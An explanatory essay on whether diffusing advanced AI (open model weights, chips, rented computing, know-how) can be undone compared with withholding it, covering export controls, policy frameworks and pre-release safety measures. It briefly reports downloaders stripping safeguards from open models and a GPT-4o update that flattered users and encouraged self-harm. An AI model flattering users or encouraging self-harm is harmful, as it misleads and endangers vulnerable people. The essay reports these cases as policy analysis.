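# Irreversibility in the choice between diffusing and withholding advanced AI technology

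## The two strategies and the claim that only one can be undone

A government or company that holds advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can diffuse it or withhold it. Diffusion means letting others obtain the technology by publishing models, selling the chips that run them, renting out computing or sharing methods. Withholding, or denial, means keeping the technology from some or all others through export controls, restricted access or secrecy. Much of the argument over the two strategies has taken place in the United States, whose companies lead the field by a small margin. Jake Sullivan, US National Security Adviser from 2021 to 2025, put the American lead over China at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026).

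Supporters of each strategy disagree about what AI will turn out to be. Another argument appeals to people who are undecided about that. According to this argument, nobody can undo diffusion, whereas a holder that withholds can change course later, although withholding works less well each year. If that is right, it should affect how sure a holder needs to be before releasing something and when it should give up withholding.

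### What a holder can spread or keep

A current AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, computers adjust these numbers using vast amounts of text and other data, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model. The finished weights, which turn a user's question into an answer, are stored as an ordinary computer file. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model and train it further for their own purposes.

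The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment with more than 100 expert contributors, describes a scale of how widely companies share their models. At the closed end, nobody outside the company can use the model. Further along, people can talk to it through an app, send it requests from their own software, or pay to give it some extra training on the company's machines. These are all forms of hosted access, in which the model stays on the provider's computers. The provider can watch how customers use it, correct a fault for everyone at once, and cut a customer off. With open weights, the developer publishes the model's parameters for anyone to download and run, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1. A few developers also publish the training data and code.

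People who download an open-weight model can keep sensitive data on their own machines, adapt the model to a language its developer neglected, and search it for flaws. They can also remove its safeguards, meaning the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests.

Training and running models takes specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), linked in large clusters. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that, as of May 2025, the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance and China 15 per cent. Chips are physical goods, so a government can require a licence to export them. A customer who cannot buy chips may still be able to rent time on someone else's, which is also a form of hosted access because the chips stay with the provider.

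Know-how consists of the methods and skills that people carry with them or describe in papers. It spreads when researchers publish or change employers.

An actor denied access by a technology's holder may find a substitute, meaning another route to a comparable capability. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) lists the main ones: independent development, theft, leaks, access bought through intermediaries, a competitor's release, and distillation, in which a developer trains a model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. A substitute only has to be adequate for the actor's purpose. A weaker model may work well for finding software flaws but be useless for carrying out a whole intrusion on its own.

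Governments decide whether to diffuse or withhold chips. American firms design and sell most of the best GPUs, but the US government decides who may buy them and has restricted sales to China since 2022. Companies, for now, decide whether to release model weights. Segal points out that American private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024, against roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025, and that the firms could cut weaker states off from models or computing in a dispute. A government could take over the decision about weights. The US government considered doing so, but in July 2024 its telecommunications agency, the NTIA, found too little evidence to justify restrictions and recommended that officials keep collecting evidence.

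A company and a government may also decide differently on the same facts. In Commey's model, a laboratory weighs its profit against only the share of the harm it bears, whereas a planner acting for society counts all of the harm.

### Superweapon or general-purpose technology

Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, interviewed dozens of company staff, academics and officials about American AI exports. They found that the camps disagreed largely about how soon and how suddenly AI would transform the world.

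Those who favour withholding tend to compare AI with the atomic bomb. In a superweapon world, a lead in AI gives decisive power, so a rival's access is very dangerous. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in a widely read 2024 memo, where he expected breakthroughs within a few years that could bring explosive economic growth, new biological weapons and powerful tools for cyberattack. If he is right, a lead of a few months may be worth more than any export revenue, and it makes sense to hold a rival back even briefly. Aschenbrenner therefore objected to building the most important data centres in the Gulf states, where a host government could steal weights or seize the building. Carnegie cites Egypt's seizure of the Suez Canal in 1956 as one parallel. Some in this camp add that every extra contender at the frontier leaves all of them less time for careful safety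 testing.

Those who favour diffusion compare AI with electricity. They expect it to spread gradually through the whole economy as a general-purpose technology, so putting it to work in many industries matters more than getting it first. Carnegie quotes the scholars Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who found that such technologies have historically affected the balance of power in ways that were "broad, delayed, and shaped by indirect productivity spillovers". On this view, withholding AI protects little and is expensive for exporters, whose customers turn to a rival supplier or build up their own industry. They argue that Britain's controls on textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution mainly shrank the market for British firms. Speed also matters, because a customer that has built its systems on one supplier's cloud finds it expensive to move. Chatham House's *AI export controls are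 not the best bargaining chip* (2026) similarly argues that the race now depends partly on who can bring a model to market and collect the productivity gains soonest.

The choice of picture affects both the goal and the policy tools. Arms control works by counting and capping weapons. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) objects that AI has nothing comparable to count, since states compete over inputs such as computing, chip factories, talent and energy.

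Some analysts would instead trade access for concessions, for instance by selling chips only to countries that accept monitoring or strict security for data centres. Carnegie calls this a strategy of leverage. It combines diffusion and withholding, and whoever adopts it still has to decide in each deal what access to grant.

### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

Either picture settles the strategy for a person who is certain of it. Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an essay that *Foreign Affairs* published in January, is for policymakers who are not certain. Feldman is a law student who previously built AI systems in the US government. The essay replaces the single contrast between bomb and electricity with three questions:

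- Will AI progress accelerate toward superintelligence, meaning AI that far outpaces humans and can improve itself, or will it stay "bounded and jagged", impressive in places but uneven and subject to limits?
- Will rivals find breakthroughs easy to copy, or will catching up be slow and costly?
- Is China racing for the frontier, or is it concentrating on putting existing AI to use and imitating American advances later?

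Two answers to each question give eight possible worlds, and the sensible American policy changes from one to the next.

| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Policy that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Tighten export controls as far as enforcement allows; guard weights and data centres; seek joint restraint with Beijing |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Slow down enough for safety to keep pace; give allies secure access and prevent wider spread |
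| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Build resilience to AI-enabled attacks; use chip controls, at most, to buy time |
| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Use a short lead to block others or to strengthen defences; spread American systems abroad |
| Five | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Get American systems into wide use early; keep controls that slow China without hampering sales elsewhere |
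| Six | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Bring partners in at a measured pace; keep critical parts at home |
| Seven | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Make diffusion a pillar of foreign policy; consider publishing safe versions of key systems |
| Eight | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Compete on deployment and scale, as with 5G mobile networks |

World One is close to the superweapon picture, and Worlds Seven and Eight are close to the electricity picture. The rows in between complicate this contrast. AI is just as powerful in World Three as in World One, but denial achieves far less because rivals quickly copy each advance. Denial is therefore the right strategy only if AI is hard to copy as well as powerful. In World Five, AI never becomes decisive, but some controls remain useful alongside a drive to export.

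Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that the answers lie on a spectrum, and they want officials to assign probabilities to them. They also note that policy can change those probabilities. Tighter export controls make catching up harder, and whether China decides to race will depend partly on how hard catching up looks.

They advise officials to start with the world that seems most likely and test each proposed policy against it. Officials should then hedge against the worlds where the United States is most exposed, even if these seem unlikely. That means finding out which policies work across several worlds, which ones the government could reverse if the predicted future shifts, and which would do damage if the first guess was wrong. Intelligence agencies should watch for changes in the pace of frontier progress, the speed at which others replicate new capabilities, and Chinese investment.

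Sullivan and Feldman do not sort actual policies by how reversible they are, but Sullivan has publicly criticized one. After the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to license exports to China of the H200, an advanced Nvidia chip, he told The New York Times that the country was "literally handing away our advantage". Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) used the essay's first question to defend the same decision. It argued that the strictest controls make sense only if superintelligence is close, and that progress had by then stalled. Progress during the rest of 2026 has made the second claim outdated. Even so, the episode shows that people can share the framework and disagree completely about a given sale, depending on which world they think they are in.

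### The argument from asymmetry

Asking which policies a government could reverse becomes an argument for withholding once someone adds that denial passes the test and diffusion fails it. Various writers supply the parts. Assembled, the argument has four premises:

1. Diffusion is irreversible. Once others have the technology, the original holder cannot take it back.
2. A holder can relax denial. Whatever it has withheld, it can still release later.
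3. Denial weakens with time. Others find substitutes, so each further year of withholding prevents less of the feared harm.
4. Evidence will arrive. The holder will learn more about whether it is in a superweapon world or a general-purpose technology world.

The conclusion is that an unsure holder should lean towards withholding at first, but only for a limited time. If AI turns out to be a general-purpose technology, a holder that withholds loses sales and goodwill, but it can release the technology once it notices the mistake. If AI turns out to be a superweapon, a holder that diffuses has armed a rival and cannot undo this. Since more evidence is on the way, it is better to risk the mistake that can be corrected. Economists would say that withholding has option value, the extra worth of a choice that leaves others open while information comes in. This can justify withholding even when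 the odds alone slightly favour release. The time limit follows from the third premise, since at some point withholding no longer prevents enough harm to justify what the holder loses by it.

Writers on open weights state the first premise most firmly. Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that nobody can roll back all the copies already in circulation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise treats the international spread of risk from released weights as irreversible, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls this problem the "irreversibility dilemma". On chips, AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* argues that once American companies sell GPUs, they lose all control over what customers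 do with them.

The claim that diffusion cannot be undone applies to a particular model or shipment. A government that permits open release this year can still forbid it next year for models that do not yet exist. The NTIA relied on this in 2024 when it said its recommendation preserved the option to restrict future classes of weights. Officials can therefore defend either permitting release or withholding as a way to keep options open.

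The plainest support for the second premise is that whoever withholds a technology still has it. A company can publish next year the weights it keeps private today, and a government can grant a licence it used to refuse, as the United States did with the H200. Hosted access gives the holder even more flexibility, because a provider can widen or withdraw it without handing over the model.

People on both sides of the debate over export controls accept some version of the third premise. Among the critics, CEPA, a Washington think tank, says that controls offer a temporary head start at best, and the Internet Governance Project (2026) observes that the debate has moved from whether chip controls can contain China to how long they can delay it. Many supporters would reply that they only ever wanted lead time. For models, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis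 finds* (2026) reports a UK government estimate that the best open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. Denial may also stop working sooner because it prompts others to build alternatives. Drawing on earlier technologies, *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that the mere possibility of being cut off led both allies and rivals to do so.

Sullivan and Feldman's advice to track signals rests on the fourth premise. But a company deciding about its weights may see the evidence well before a government deciding about chips, because, as Segal notes, knowledge of what new models can do is held mainly inside the leading laboratories.

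The second and third premises are in tension. A holder that can always relax denial later has a reason to wait for evidence, but if denial is becoming less effective, the protection shrinks while the holder waits. In Commey's model, a sophisticated adversary under restriction acquires a substitute at a random time, with a constant rate of 0.95 a year in the baseline case. The chance that it still lacks one after t years is e^(−0.95t), which is about 39 per cent after one year and 15 per cent after two. Commey assumed this rate rather than estimating it from data. If the rate is right, a government that needs two years to learn that it lives in a superweapon world will usually find that the adversary already has a substitute. If the evidence instead favours release, the government can still release the technology, but customers may have settled on another supplier by then, and the release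 will win back less than it would have at the start.

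## Published model weights and know-how: what can be recalled

The first premise of the asymmetry argument, that nobody can undo diffusion, looks strongest for published weights. Anyone who downloads them has a complete working copy of the model and needs nothing further from the developer. It is less clear how much follows from this, because the copy may matter less each year and the developer can do a fair amount before publication to limit what it can be used for. Know-how lasts differently, because much of it is held by people, who forget, retire and change jobs.

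### After the files are out

Developers usually first publish model weights on a hosting site such as Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models, but they can do without one. In December 2023, according to the NTIA's *AI Model Weights*, the French company Mistral AI released a model through BitTorrent, a protocol in which users fetch pieces of a file from one another, so there is no central server to shut down. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts the downloads of a single OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, at more than 3 million a month.

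People who download a model train it further on their own data, compress it to run on cheaper machines, or merge it with other models. This takes far less money and skill than training a model from scratch. Some do it to remove the safeguards, and Casper and colleagues report that thousands of text models modified for that purpose are in circulation. People republish the modified versions, often in another country, and others modify those. After a few rounds, it is hard to tell which original model a given file came from.

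Finally, people run the model on their own machines, where the developer can neither see misuse nor stop it.

A provider that hosts its models can withdraw a version from all users or cut off individual customers. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of its main models, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version for every user, which it could do because the model ran on its own machines. OpenAI (2024) described how it and Microsoft had detected several state-backed hacking groups using its models and disrupted their operations. It noted that if the weights had been published, the groups could have run the models on their own hardware without dealing with OpenAI.

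Hosted access is not fully reversible either. A provider can close an account, but it cannot retrieve the answers it has already sent, and a rival that has distilled a model from those answers keeps the model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

### OpenAI's delay of its open model

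In the summer of 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release of the company's first open language model since GPT-2 in 2019, a week before the planned launch and without setting a new date. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025), Altman wanted more time for safety tests, especially in "high-risk areas". Aidan Clark, a senior researcher at the company, explained, "This one can't be deprecated." Companies routinely deprecate hosted models, retiring them and moving their users to newer ones.

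OpenAI published the model in August as gpt-oss. Before publication, its researchers retrained it for harmful purposes to see how dangerous a malicious downloader could make it. Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer has reported such a test. The test suits the decision to publish weights because the developer needs to know what the worst downloader could turn the model into, whereas the provider of a hosted model mostly needs to know how it behaves as supplied. OpenAI lost a few weeks by postponing the release. If its researchers had found a serious problem a month after publication, the company could have done little more than warn people.

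### How far "irreversible" is the right word

Copies of a popular model will almost certainly persist, but the harm they do depends on what other models are available. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 outperformed another leading Chinese open model at offensive hacking tasks, setting a record for open-weight models. By late October K3's successor and a model from DeepSeek both scored more than twice as high as K3 on Moonshot's own hacking test. An attacker choosing among open models in November had little reason to pick K3, so much of any danger its release added in July would by then have existed without it.

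I would not put too much weight on this kind of ageing, because it is only relative. An old system that nobody has patched is as exposed to K3 as it was in July. Downloaders can also improve old weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, as K3 with substantially more computing spent on the later stages of training. Anyone who downloaded K3 in July therefore has the base from which Moonshot built the much stronger October model. Few of them have the computing or the staff to repeat the work, but some laboratories and governments do.

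Removing a model from hosting sites makes it harder to obtain, and how much this limits its use depends on the model. The NTIA observes that take-down requests work better against large or heavily used models, because these are more likely to run in commercial data centres. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, far more than the memory of a home computer, so most of its users have to rent machines from a company that a regulator can reach. Small models can run without rented machines, so regulators lack this means of control, but many of these models are obscure. GitHub, the code-hosting company, told the NTIA that anything posted online is obscure by default and that wide availability depends on platforms helping people find it. Taking down a little-known model may therefore come close to ending its use.

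Licences give developers limited control over weights they have published. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot attached a restrictive licence to K3's weights. Companies with lawyers will mostly comply with such terms, but they were the users least likely to do harm anyway, and the NTIA calls the terms hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the allegation that Chinese military users adopted Meta's open models even though the licence forbade it.

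A government can also ban future releases. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, reports that China published draft export controls in October 2026 that would forbid exporting AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for finding software flaws. If the controls take effect, they may constrain what Chinese developers publish next, but copies of K3 already abroad will stay there.

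Past releases also affect how officials judge new ones. The NTIA recommends looking at marginal risk, the risk that a new open model adds to what closed models, earlier open models and other technologies already allow. This is sensible, but each published model raises the baseline, so a regulator who regrets one release will find the next one harder to refuse. The NTIA recognizes this danger and says that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe model, but it does not say how a regulator should apply both principles at once.

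A developer can reverse its release policy, but doing so does not recall weights it has already published. OpenAI eventually published all of GPT-2, which stayed public after the company changed course in 2020 and kept GPT-3 on its own servers so that it could adjust access if harmful uses appeared. OpenAI later returned to open weights with gpt-oss.

### What a developer can do before release

Most corrections are impossible after publication, so they have to be made beforehand. But researchers mostly study models that are already out, and the NTIA warns that proof of a danger serious enough to justify restrictions might arrive only after the dangerous model has been released.

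One response is to release a model in stages. With GPT-2, OpenAI published a small version first and then larger ones, checked for misuse such as phishing emails at each stage, and published the full model when it saw no significant misuse. Each release was irreversible, but the early ones gave away less. A developer can instead offer a model as a hosted service first and publish the weights later, which leaves time to withdraw it. Moonshot does this, though quickly. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American government institutes for AI security, lists 16 July as the date of K3's hosted release and 27 July as the deadline for publishing its weights. The institutes found that K3's safeguards did not block it from helping with attacks, and Moonshot published the weights as promised. For K3.1 Pro the gap was 12 days,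 which is enough time to run a benchmark but not to see how people misuse a model in practice.

Weights shared with a select group can easily leak. Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and the weights were online by early March. Casper and colleagues also discuss technical compromises between releasing and withholding weights. A developer might keep part of the model on its own server so that no downloader holds all of it, but this slows the model down, and outsiders can often reconstruct a small missing part. A developer might also encrypt the weights so that the model runs without revealing them, but for now this works only on models at least ten thousand times smaller than K3.

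Developers can also filter the training data so that the model never learns the dangerous material. Models pick up most of their core knowledge in the first and longest stage of training, called pretraining, and removing it afterwards is very hard. In 2025 several groups greatly reduced what their models knew about biological threats by filtering pretraining data. In one of these experiments, Kyle O'Brien, a co-author with Casper, and other colleagues used a filter that took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training. The resulting models withstood thousands of steps of hostile retraining, each a small adjustment of the weights. However, the filter also removed many harmless documents, and the models could still answer dangerous questions when someone supplied a textbook or paper containing the answer. OpenAI's researchers tried a version of filtering on gpt-oss and found it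 ineffective. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best for whole scientific fields and poorly for narrow topics or for general traits such as toxicity. They leave open whether it can work for hacking, where the dangerous and useful knowledge are much the same.

Developers can also try to make a finished model resist tampering, but the results are weaker. Inventors of such defences often report that they withstand hostile retraining on thousands of examples, but when other researchers attack the same kinds of defences, the best last for several hundred training steps. Even a defence that lasted for thousands of steps might delay an attacker by only minutes and cost them tens of dollars. Enough retraining can undo any safeguard, so developers can realistically aim only to make removal inconvenient.

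Few developers report doing much of this. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families, one from each leading organisation. The documentation for six mentioned selecting training data for safety, at least briefly. Only gpt-oss came with tampering tests, and none of the documents mentioned tamper-resistant training or staged release. Some developers may have taken these steps without documenting them.

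### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's October release is the most informative case so far, because the company measured the same model with and without the precaution. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that K3's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily with further training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the skill to security-related text in the general data for the middle stage of training, and to security exercises in the reinforcement learning stage, where a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. The company removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

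It then tested both versions on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. Each version received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code chosen by the attacker, with the usual protections switched on. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores.

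| Model | Share of hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data removal | 90.5% |

Removing the data doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but reversed only about a sixth of the 57-point gain over K3 that the extra training had produced. This is probably because a model that becomes very good at code in general also becomes good at breaking it.

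The result leaves open whether filtering can work for hacking, because Moonshot began removing data only after K3 had been through pretraining, while the successful experiments with biology filtered the pretraining data. Filtering a coding model's data from the start might do more, but it might also make the model worse at ordinary programming. As far as I can tell, nobody has published a comparison of early and late filtering for a model of this size.

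Moonshot defended the release more by K3.1 Pro's rank in the table than by its absolute score. It said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". K3.1 Pro scored slightly below DeepSeek's open model on this test, but would have beaten it without the data removal. Moonshot added that the model was weaker than closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review.

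This is a reasonable case by Moonshot's own standard, but I think the standard is weaker than it looks. A closed model is less dangerous than an equally skilled open one because its provider can watch for attackers and cut them off. Being three months behind a closed model therefore does not show that publishing the weights adds no danger. Each time closed models improve, the standard also lets developers publish models with more hacking skill, so it delays the spread of a capability but never caps it. The precaution may not last either, because the hacking skill came from the later stages of training, and some downloaders could do more of that training themselves.

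Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It had been able to apply lessons from K3 to K3.1 Pro, but not to K3 itself.

### When a company chooses to open a model

Moonshot was willing to open a model that trailed the leaders, which is roughly what economic theory predicts. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) models a technology company that owns both a language model better than the best open alternative and some share of the software products that could use such a model. In each period, the company either opens the model permanently or keeps it closed for one more period.

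The main benefit to a company of opening its model is that outsiders who use it also improve it, so the model gets better faster and the company's own products earn more. A closed model brings in licence fees, but only the company improves it, and customers who find the fee too high use and improve the open alternative instead.

Let q be the quality of the company's model and u the quality of the open alternative, with q′ and u′ their values in the next period. Let β be the weight that the company gives to the next period compared with this one (0.9 in the baseline). The value of each choice, slightly simplified, is:

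V_open(q) = profit from own products + β × V_open(q′)

V_closed(q, u) = profit from own products + licence fees + β × max{V_open(q′), V_closed(q′, u′)}

The asymmetry is in the last terms. After opening, the company can only stay open, but after a period of staying closed it can still choose whichever is better, open or closed, which is what "max" means. Keeping that option has a drawback, because u grows while the company waits, and a better open alternative reduces what customers will pay.

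Habibi shows that if the two values are equal at some quality, the company opens the model below that quality and keeps it closed above it. The larger the company's lead, the more it gives up in fees by opening. Its interest in opening first rises and then falls with its share of products. A company with few products of its own depends on fees and stays closed, one with a moderate share gains most from outside improvements, and one that owns most of the products can improve the model well enough alone. Habibi also finds that a company that stays closed sets its fee below the level that would earn the most today, to keep customers from improving the open rival.

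Data on actual releases fit the main prediction. When a model's lead over the best open model was 10 points larger on a 100-point benchmark, its developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to make it open.

The model is useful for the wider question mainly because it leaves out misuse and uncertainty about how dangerous the technology is. Its company therefore never waits in order to learn something, only because waiting is profitable. A company that behaves this way will take the irreversible step of releasing its weights when its commercial lead is small, whether or not that is safe. It is somewhat reassuring that a small lead over existing open models also means a small addition to what anyone can already download. But "small" here refers to general quality, and K3.1 Pro's hacking score shows that one dangerous skill can rise much faster than the rest.

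### Know-how

Habibi also tested whether outsiders respond to an open model. The study compared the GitHub activity of language-model researchers around Meta's release of LLaMA with that of programmers working on popular projects outside AI, in a sample of 11,212 people. Researchers' activity dipped in the week of the release, perhaps because they were trying the model out, and then climbed. The estimated increase was between 40 and 140 per cent, depending on the method and the period. GPT-4 came out three weeks after LLaMA and could have affected the result, but a comparison that stopped the day before GPT-4's launch still found an increase, though a smaller one.

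GitHub activity is a crude measure of skill, but it suggests that publishing weights produces know-how as well as copies. Even if every LLaMA file were deleted, people would keep the skills they learned by working with it.

Published papers are as hard to recall as weights, and easier to use. Researchers at Google described the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in a 2017 paper. Google later kept its largest models closed, but its competitors already had the idea. A company can stop publishing, and several have become more secretive, but this affects only future discoveries.

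Staff moves are no easier to reverse. A court can order a former employee to return documents but can hardly make them forget which expensive experiments failed, which may be the most useful thing a competitor could learn. California, where several leading laboratories are based, does not enforce most contracts that bar staff from joining a rival.

Some know-how spreads less easily because it is tacit, meaning that people can do the thing but cannot fully write down how. In the 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to build a new type of laser and found that none succeeded from written instructions alone. Those that succeeded had personal contact with someone who had already built one. Tacit skill can also disappear. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that if a generation passed without anyone designing nuclear weapons, much of the ability to design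 them would be lost, even though the documents remained. The United States had a smaller problem of this kind in the 2000s, when it struggled to remake a material for an old warhead because it had kept few records and most of the experienced staff had left.

So "irreversible" describes written know-how better than know-how learned through practice. It is hard to say how much of AI know-how is of each kind. Moonshot attributes K3.1 Pro's gains partly to reworking its training software, scheduling and test environments, a skill that teams learn by doing and that is hard to convey in a paper. A newcomer with the published recipe might need a long time to match it. But unlike newcomers to lasers or warheads, newcomers to AI can download open models that write and debug code well, which can provide some of the help that once had to come from an experienced colleague.

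### Adopters who come to depend on open weights

Adopters may also find the technology hard to give up. On 20 November 2026 the chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and of the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises the report's case studies. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, hosted in the United States, in a support assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Neither Airbnb nor the delivery company DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer.

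The chairs compare this with Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese makers of telephone network equipment. A House committee warned in 2012 that the equipment was a threat, but carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to pay for its removal. The chairs write that removing a foreign technology once it is this deeply embedded "takes years and costs American taxpayers billions of dollars."

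The chairs draw an analogy and do not measure how long a replacement would take. Replacing a model should be easier in some ways than replacing network equipment, which is installed on masts across the countryside. A model is a file, and a company can test a new one alongside it. The company would still have to repeat its customisation on the new model and recheck everything built around it. It would also need a suitable alternative, and the committee finds that the United States has no open-weight model that competes on price and performance.

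Finding the models may be the slowest part. The House Homeland Security Committee says much of the use is hard to track, and one group of its recommendations is headed "Know What Is Running". Repeated modification makes tracking harder, since a product may contain a model that someone trained from a Qwen descendant and then renamed. Researchers can test whether two given models are related, but Casper and colleagues estimate that mapping the relationships among all the models on a site such as Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons.

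The committee considers open release a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. If so, the dependence is unusual, because the irreversibility of open weights also protects the adopter. Alibaba could cut off a customer that rents its hosted service, but it cannot switch off the copies of Qwen that Airbnb already has. It could still withhold the next version.

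## Chips and rented computing: what can be taken back

A government that regrets selling chips is in a better position than a developer that regrets publishing model weights. The buyer can't copy a GPU like a file, so it has only the chips that arrived, which break and fall behind newer ones. A provider that rents out computing can end the service the same day. In both cases, the buyer keeps whatever it has already made with the computing.

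### How sold chips lose their value

The best public record of chip failures in a large AI cluster comes from Meta's 2024 paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. Meta trained the model on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips at once. Over 54 days, faulty chips interrupted the training 148 times, and errors in their attached memory interrupted it another 72 times. If each of these 220 interruptions had meant a dead chip, Meta would have been losing about 9 per cent of its chips a year. The true loss was probably lower, because technicians can reset or repair some faulty chips. But these chips were new and in a well-run data centre, and older ones may fail more often.

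With enough maintenance, GPUs can last much longer than a few years. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran Titan, a supercomputer with 18,688 GPUs, for nearly seven years, although engineers had to rework the GPU assemblies or circuit boards three times. Company accounts suggest a similar lifespan. Alphabet spreads the cost of its servers over six years, and in 2025 Amazon cut its estimate of the useful life of some servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing so fast. These figures are estimates of how long a server will be worth running, and servers usually still work after that.

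A seller can hasten the decline of chips it has sold by refusing spare parts and repairs, but buyers can turn to other repairers or strip broken machines for parts. News reports in July 2025 described about a dozen small Chinese firms that repaired Nvidia chips the United States had barred from sale in China. Withdrawing software support works even more slowly. Nvidia did not drop its 2017 generation of data-centre chips from new versions of its programming tools until 2025, and owners can keep using the old versions. Older chips also need more electricity for the same work, which matters most where power is scarce.

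### The weight of past sales

Past sales lose importance mainly because the world keeps installing newer and faster chips. Suppose sales stop today. Let d be the share of the sold chips that fail each year, and g the factor by which total computing grows each year. After t years, the weight of the past sales, compared with their weight on the day sales stopped, is:

w(t) = (1 − d)^t / g^t

After sales stop, the chips already sold make up a shrinking share of the world's AI computing, because some of them fail and the total grows. If 10 per cent of the remaining chips fail each year and total computing doubles each year, then after three years 73 per cent of the chips still work and total computing is eight times larger. The chips' share of the total is then about 9 per cent of what it was when sales stopped, so chips that made up a fifth of the world's AI computing would make up less than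 2 per cent.

Most of the decline in this example comes from growth in installed computing power. If no chip ever failed, the figure after three years would be 12.5 per cent instead of 9, so refusing spare parts gains the seller little. Actual growth may be faster than the example assumes. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in early 2025 that the computing power of installed Nvidia chips was growing by about 2.3 times a year. At that rate, the remaining weight after three years would be 6 per cent.

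Summing the formula's declining weight over all later years gives the total effect of a regretted sale. Under the example's assumptions, this total equals about 15 months at the original level. Stopping sales therefore has roughly the same effect as letting the buyer use the chips at full weight for 15 months and then removing them all.

This measure compares the buyer with everyone else, so it suits a government that fears being overtaken better than one that fears what the buyer can do in absolute terms. A buyer that cannot get new chips anywhere still has 73 per cent of its old ones after three years, and they may provide most of its computing power. Those chips also become more useful as models improve. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 fits into the memory of 35 H100s, so someone who bought five eight-chip servers in 2023 can now run an open model far better than any that existed at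 the time of the sale.

The main thing a government cannot take back is what the buyer produces while it has the chips. Training the biggest Llama 3 model took about 31 million GPU-hours, or roughly 11 weeks on 16,384 H100s. A buyer with that many chips could train several such models before a government noticed its mistake and stopped sales. Stopping sales would not take back the finished models or the skills of the staff who trained them.

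How much a government gains by stopping chip sales therefore depends on how the feared harm comes about. If it comes from one dangerous model, stopping sales after the buyer has trained that model prevents almost none of it. If it comes from continuous use, such as running huge numbers of AI agents or training successive generations of models, the buyer needs a steady supply of new chips, so stopping sales prevents much more. The *recoverable share*, r, is the share of the feared harm that can still be avoided if a holder releases the technology and then withdraws it. For chips, r could be close to 0 in the first case and well above a half in the second.

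### From outright sale to rental

A holder can keep more control by choosing how it supplies the computing.

| Form of access | What the holder can do later | What the recipient keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Outright sale | Refuse further chips, parts and support | The chips while they last, plus models and skills |
| Sale with location checks | Also notice when chips may have moved, and act against the dealer or buyer | The chips while they last, plus models and skills |
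| Sale with a renewable licence built into the chip | Let the licence lapse, so that the chip slows down or stops | Models and skills, and the chips if tampering succeeds |
| Rented computing | End the service at once | Models and skills |

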